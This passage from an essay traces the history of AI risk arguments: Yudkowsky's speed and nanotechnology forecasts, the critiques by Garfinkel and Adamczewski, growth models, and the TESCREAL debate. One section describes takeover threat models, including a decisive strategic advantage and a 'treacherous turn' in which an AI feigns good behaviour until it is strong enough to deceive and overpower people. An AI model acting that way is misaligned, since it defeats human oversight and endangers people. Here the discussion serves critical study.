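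The estimate that AI could think a million times faster than humans stayed the same when Yudkowsky replaced Drexler's calculation with an unrelated one. That may be a coincidence, or Yudkowsky may have stopped looking once he reached the number he expected. When he and Soares later accounted for the number of steps in a thought, their estimate fell to 10,000 times. This hundredfold drop on the first careful count suggests that people had been repeating the figure of a million without checking it. Yudkowsky and Soares still thought physics might allow a millionfold speedup.

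For nanotechnology, most later writers cite Drexler or Freitas. Bostrom, for example, cited Drexler's *Nanosystems* when he estimated a star's computing power. The argument from living cells is newer, but it doesn't cover hard materials, and Yudkowsky and Soares still relied on Freitas for those.

The literature was small enough for a few texts to have great influence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on his subject. By March 2012 the Singularity Institute had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had produced in the previous eleven years combined. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, found in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) that the published case for worrying about catastrophic AI accidents consisted mostly of *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky's essays and a handful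 of shorter pieces, with very little detailed criticism.

### When predictions failed

The Singularity Institute existed partly because of a forecast about nanotechnology that later failed. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel recalls that Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought somebody would almost certainly use it to destroy the world. The institute was meant to prevent this by building a superintelligence first. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected its AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute had begun designing a programming language, Flare, for the project.

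Neither technology arrived by 2010, but the institute survived with a different purpose. Yudkowsky had decided that a superintelligence would itself be deadly unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. He changed his mind in the early 2000s, well before the forecasts failed, which counts against the suspicion that the cause had outlived its justification. He has since disowned what he wrote before 2003, and his defenders also point out that he had called the 2001 date "only a guess".

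But this change was about an AI's goals, and Yudkowsky kept most of his earlier picture of its powers. When Hanson pressed him during their 2008 debate on how big a jump he had in mind, Yudkowsky suggested that once an AI had nanotechnology, economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week.

That figure is hard to reconcile even with the physics the Extropians liked. If output per joule stayed the same, it would take the power of about five million Suns, and the nearest other star is four light years away. With only the Sun's energy, each joule would have to produce about five million times as much as now. Physical limits might permit such a gain in computing, but hardly in steel or food. The estimate makes sense only if headroom, thinking speed and nanotechnology all turn out favourably.

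Garfinkel thought the decade after the debate had gone badly for Yudkowsky's side. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team in a basement with a few deep insights and little computing power, but AI advanced through huge amounts of computing and data, which was closer to what Hanson had argued. Hanson hadn't foreseen deep learning either. Garfinkel warned that he had deliberately picked bad predictions, that a complete record would look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something in the post.

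Yudkowsky grew more confident of disaster over the same period, even though one of the original mechanisms had become less plausible. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky recalled putting the probability at around 50% in the early 2010s, and that by 2022 he was publicly treating disaster as virtually certain. He had other reasons for his growing confidence, including the rapid progress of AI and the slow progress of methods to control it.

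### How the case for AI risk shifted

Other people did give up the assumption that AI abilities would increase in a sudden jump. Tom Adamczewski, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, traced this change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). Adamczewski identified three parts of the argument in *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from an AI with the wrong goals, its abilities increase in a sudden jump, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely.

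The jump supports several other steps in the argument. It gives one AI a large enough lead over its rivals to take over the world, which Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. If AI improves gradually, other systems will be nearly as capable. The jump also prevents people from learning by trial and error, because no weaker version makes the same mistakes first. And it makes it more plausible that an AI would behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, which is known as a "treacherous turn". In a gradual takeoff, less skilful systems would probably try to deceive people earlier and get caught.

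Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability but kept the concern about AI goals. They argued that people could lose control of the future by handing most of the economy to AIs with slightly different goals. A reader of Adamczewski's summary pointed out that an AI must be far ahead of the next-best AI to take over alone, but people can lose influence if AIs are only far ahead of people. Other writers worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that these later arguments were generally less detailed than the one they replaced.

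Garfinkel had described a warning sign for this situation, which he called "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, those reasons may not explain the interest. He compared it to a check-engine light, which is a reason to look under the bonnet but doesn't prove that anything is broken.

The drift has innocent explanations. People with different worries had joined the field, so the average argument could have changed without anyone changing their mind. One reader thought many of the early members had never considered a sudden jump likely, only likely enough to prepare for. Another suggested that progress in machine learning had made the jump unnecessary to the argument, in which case the new arguments were a response to evidence. If people can build most of a dangerous system's abilities themselves, the system doesn't have to acquire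 them all by rewriting itself.

In an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel said that reading *Superintelligence* had first drawn him to the subject, but that he now thought a catastrophic accident was roughly ten times less likely than he had believed then. He compared the classic arguments to a mathematical proof with a doubtful assumption and some missing steps, which leaves the theorem unproved but not refuted. He still supported more work on AI safety, and said that society should spend at least five times as much on it as a studio had spent on the animated film *The Boss Baby*.

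He also explained how gaps in the arguments could have gone unnoticed for years. A reader finds a step that doesn't seem to follow, but the subject is unfamiliar and the people who accept the argument are clever. The reader assumes that somebody has dealt with the problem in a private document, and says nothing. The next reader sees no objections and concludes that experts have checked the argument thoroughly. Howie Lempel, the interviewer, called this an information cascade.

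The replies to Adamczewski's summary from the year before contain a small example. One reader guessed that the piece had already circulated privately, and felt discouraged from commenting because insiders had probably discussed every point. The reader raised some questions anyway, but others with the same worry may not have commented at all.

Garfinkel gave another reason, which doesn't depend on social pressure. People can sense that an argument is wrong long before they can say why, especially when it uses vague concepts such as intelligence and goals. Zeno argued in ancient Greece that motion is impossible, and by Garfinkel's account no one clearly explained the flaw in his reasoning until about 1900. Garfinkel therefore thought common-sense doubts about AI risk deserved some weight, even when the doubters argued badly.

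### What outsiders concluded

Physicists agree that computers could become far more powerful, and chip engineers broadly agree that machines could think much faster than people, though not that they would do so at the start of a takeoff. The reviewers from outside the community found molecular manufacturing unproven at best.

The outside evidence on runaway growth is more interesting. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled what would happen if machines took over the production of ideas. In a simplified version, the stock of ideas A grows according to

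dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where φ describes how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite at time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting stock. If φ is zero, growth is exponential, and if it is below zero, growth slows down.

This is the same condition as in the model with returns to research r, where efficiency is S = R^r and AI does research at a rate proportional to S. Differentiating gives dS/dt proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), so φ equals 1 − 1/r, which is above zero exactly when r is above 1. Two groups with different training therefore reached the same threshold. The economists also found that a few essential tasks that machines can't do could hold back the whole economy, much as Amdahl's law limits a partly automated laboratory.

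The agreement isn't completely independent, because economists took up the question after Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had made it famous. But the economists derived the answer with their own methods, and their equations don't depend on nanotechnology or the speed of neurons.

AI researchers are divided over an argument that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. When AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016 and 2023, about half of those who answered gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly right. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, belongs to the community that developed the argument, and question wording can affect answers, but about half the respondents still thought it more likely wrong than right. In 2018, Garfinkel had the impression that many AI researchers, perhaps most, found the further claim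 of a catastrophic accident implausible when they heard a short version of it.

### "Late to the transhumanist party"

In 2013 a LessWrong member with some training in materials science asked in *For FAI* why people on the forum took molecular nanotechnology for granted. The member wrote, "maybe I'm just late to the transhumanist party", and joked that the explanation must have come with an invitation that got lost in the mail.

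The member already believed that a superhuman AI could take over the world by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents. Adding nanotechnology made the story more vivid but less probable, because two things together can't be more likely than either alone. It also set off "every crackpot alarm I have". The member would have dismissed the whole subject on first hearing that a smart computer leads to tiny robots, and kept reading only because Yudkowsky's other essays had earned some goodwill.

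Readers gave several justifications in their replies. Some agreed that nanotechnology was an unnecessary detail, and one had always taken it as one of a dozen possible inventions. Others said that living cells prove nanotechnology can work. A biologist answered that cells prove something much more modest. They build everything from a few dozen standard parts and make mistakes at every stage, so about a tenth of the large proteins in a human body contain a wrong amino acid. Someone else replied that birds would have been a poor guide to what a jet can do.

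Around the same time, another reader, who had looked in *Engines of Creation* without finding the reason, asked the forum why slightly older transhumanists expected nanotechnology to do almost magical things within decades. Most of the answers described what the technology could do rather than why people had expected it to happen so soon. One person suggested that the enthusiasm came from Neal Stephenson's 1995 novel *The Diamond Age*, but others pointed out that the Extropians had been enthusiastic before it appeared.

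Two discussions are a small sample, and people also ask for explanations of well-established ideas. But these discussions are informative because long-standing members disagreed about what the claim was. Some defended Drexler's factories, some artificial cells, and others thought the details didn't matter. If the community had accepted nanotechnology because of one strong argument, more of its members would probably have given that argument.

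### Comparing the four assumptions

| Assumption | Do later writers derive it afresh? | Did confidence move? | Do outsiders agree? | Can newcomers find the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headroom | Yes, from published physics | Little reason for it to | Yes, and physicists had it first | Yes, though the details are hard to check |
| Thinking speed | Only recently | Somewhat, from a million to at least 10,000 | On what is possible, less on when | Partly |
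| Runaway growth | Yes, from data on research | Yes, for many people | Divided | Yes, and critics can test them |
| Nanotechnology | Partly, from living cells | Dates and materials changed more than its role | Plausible in principle, unproven in practice | Often not |

The assumption about nanotechnology looks the most inherited, and the one about headroom, the gap between current computers and the physical limits, looks the least. The physics of headroom is sound, but many writers also inherited the inference that AI will improve very fast because computers could be vastly better. The size of the gap has almost no effect on the speed of improvement. This inference was already common on the Extropians list, and few people tried to derive it.

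The table also leaves out the ideas the community discarded. Its members gave up Flare and the plan to write an AI by hand, and many stopped expecting a sudden jump. If they had simply preserved their founding beliefs, they would have kept more of them.

### Critics of the whole tradition

Some critics think the physics matters less than the politics. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement, coined the term TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as one connected movement. In a 2024 paper, they trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the same discriminatory attitudes persist, and that companies use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

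*TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, summarizes the historical claim that the race between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to build AGI grew out of this movement. The evidence from Thiel and Altman gives the claim some support. The paper's practical advice is to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that Gebru and Torres object to developing a system whose uses nobody has defined. This is a reasonable engineering point, and it would hold whatever the origins of the people who want such a system.

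Gleiberman, in a draft paper from the University of Antwerp, argues that effective altruists reversed transhumanism's optimism as a strategy, presenting themselves as guardians against dangerous technologies while still advocating their creation. The contrast between Clemmensen and Yudkowsky fits this reversal, but a strategy isn't needed to explain it. Yudkowsky gave reasons for changing his mind, and he now wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

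Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, offers a less hostile account in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), a study of mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three conceptions of the posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar, and all of them combine continuity with radical change. Her work makes it harder to treat transhumanism as a single doctrine that people either inherited or didn't.

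Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, criticizes the forecasts more directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that exponential trends always end and that the promise of salvation through technology suits the billionaires who fund it. The argument about trends is more useful here because anyone can check it against data. Dennard scaling did end, but computing for AI kept growing by other means. The argument about billionaires might explain why an idea attracts money, but it doesn't show whether the idea is true.

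AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a related complaint. People start by speculating that superintelligence may exist one day, then treat its arrival as given and fit every other policy around it, so not building it is no longer considered an option. This fairly describes Clemmensen's essay, in which the singularity is inevitable and only its timing is uncertain. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky's recent work, since he campaigns for a treaty to prevent superintelligence.

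Ozy Brennan, who writes about effective altruism, gives the most detailed reply to Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan concedes that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they no longer notice, just as Republicans and Democrats both take elections for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to accelerate it, yet both expect it to transform the world soon. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the seven TESCREAL ideas as if they accepted them all. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years.

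Brennan is right that an idea's origin can't refute it. Chemists inherited much of their equipment from alchemists, and it would be a mistake to reject distillation for that reason. We can't determine the value of r from an idea's origin, but the origin does affect how much weight to give to the number of people who agree, and it can explain why a weak argument went unchallenged.

Much of the field has moved to evidence that the Extropians never had. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, described the risks in terms that machine-learning researchers recognized from their own work. The 2026 reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on whether AI is speeding up research rely on counts of experiments, code changes and hours of human help, which a reader can assess without knowing Drexler's work. But the laboratories did inherit the question of whether machines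 would speed up their own improvement, which Good and the Extropians were asking decades before anyone could measure it.
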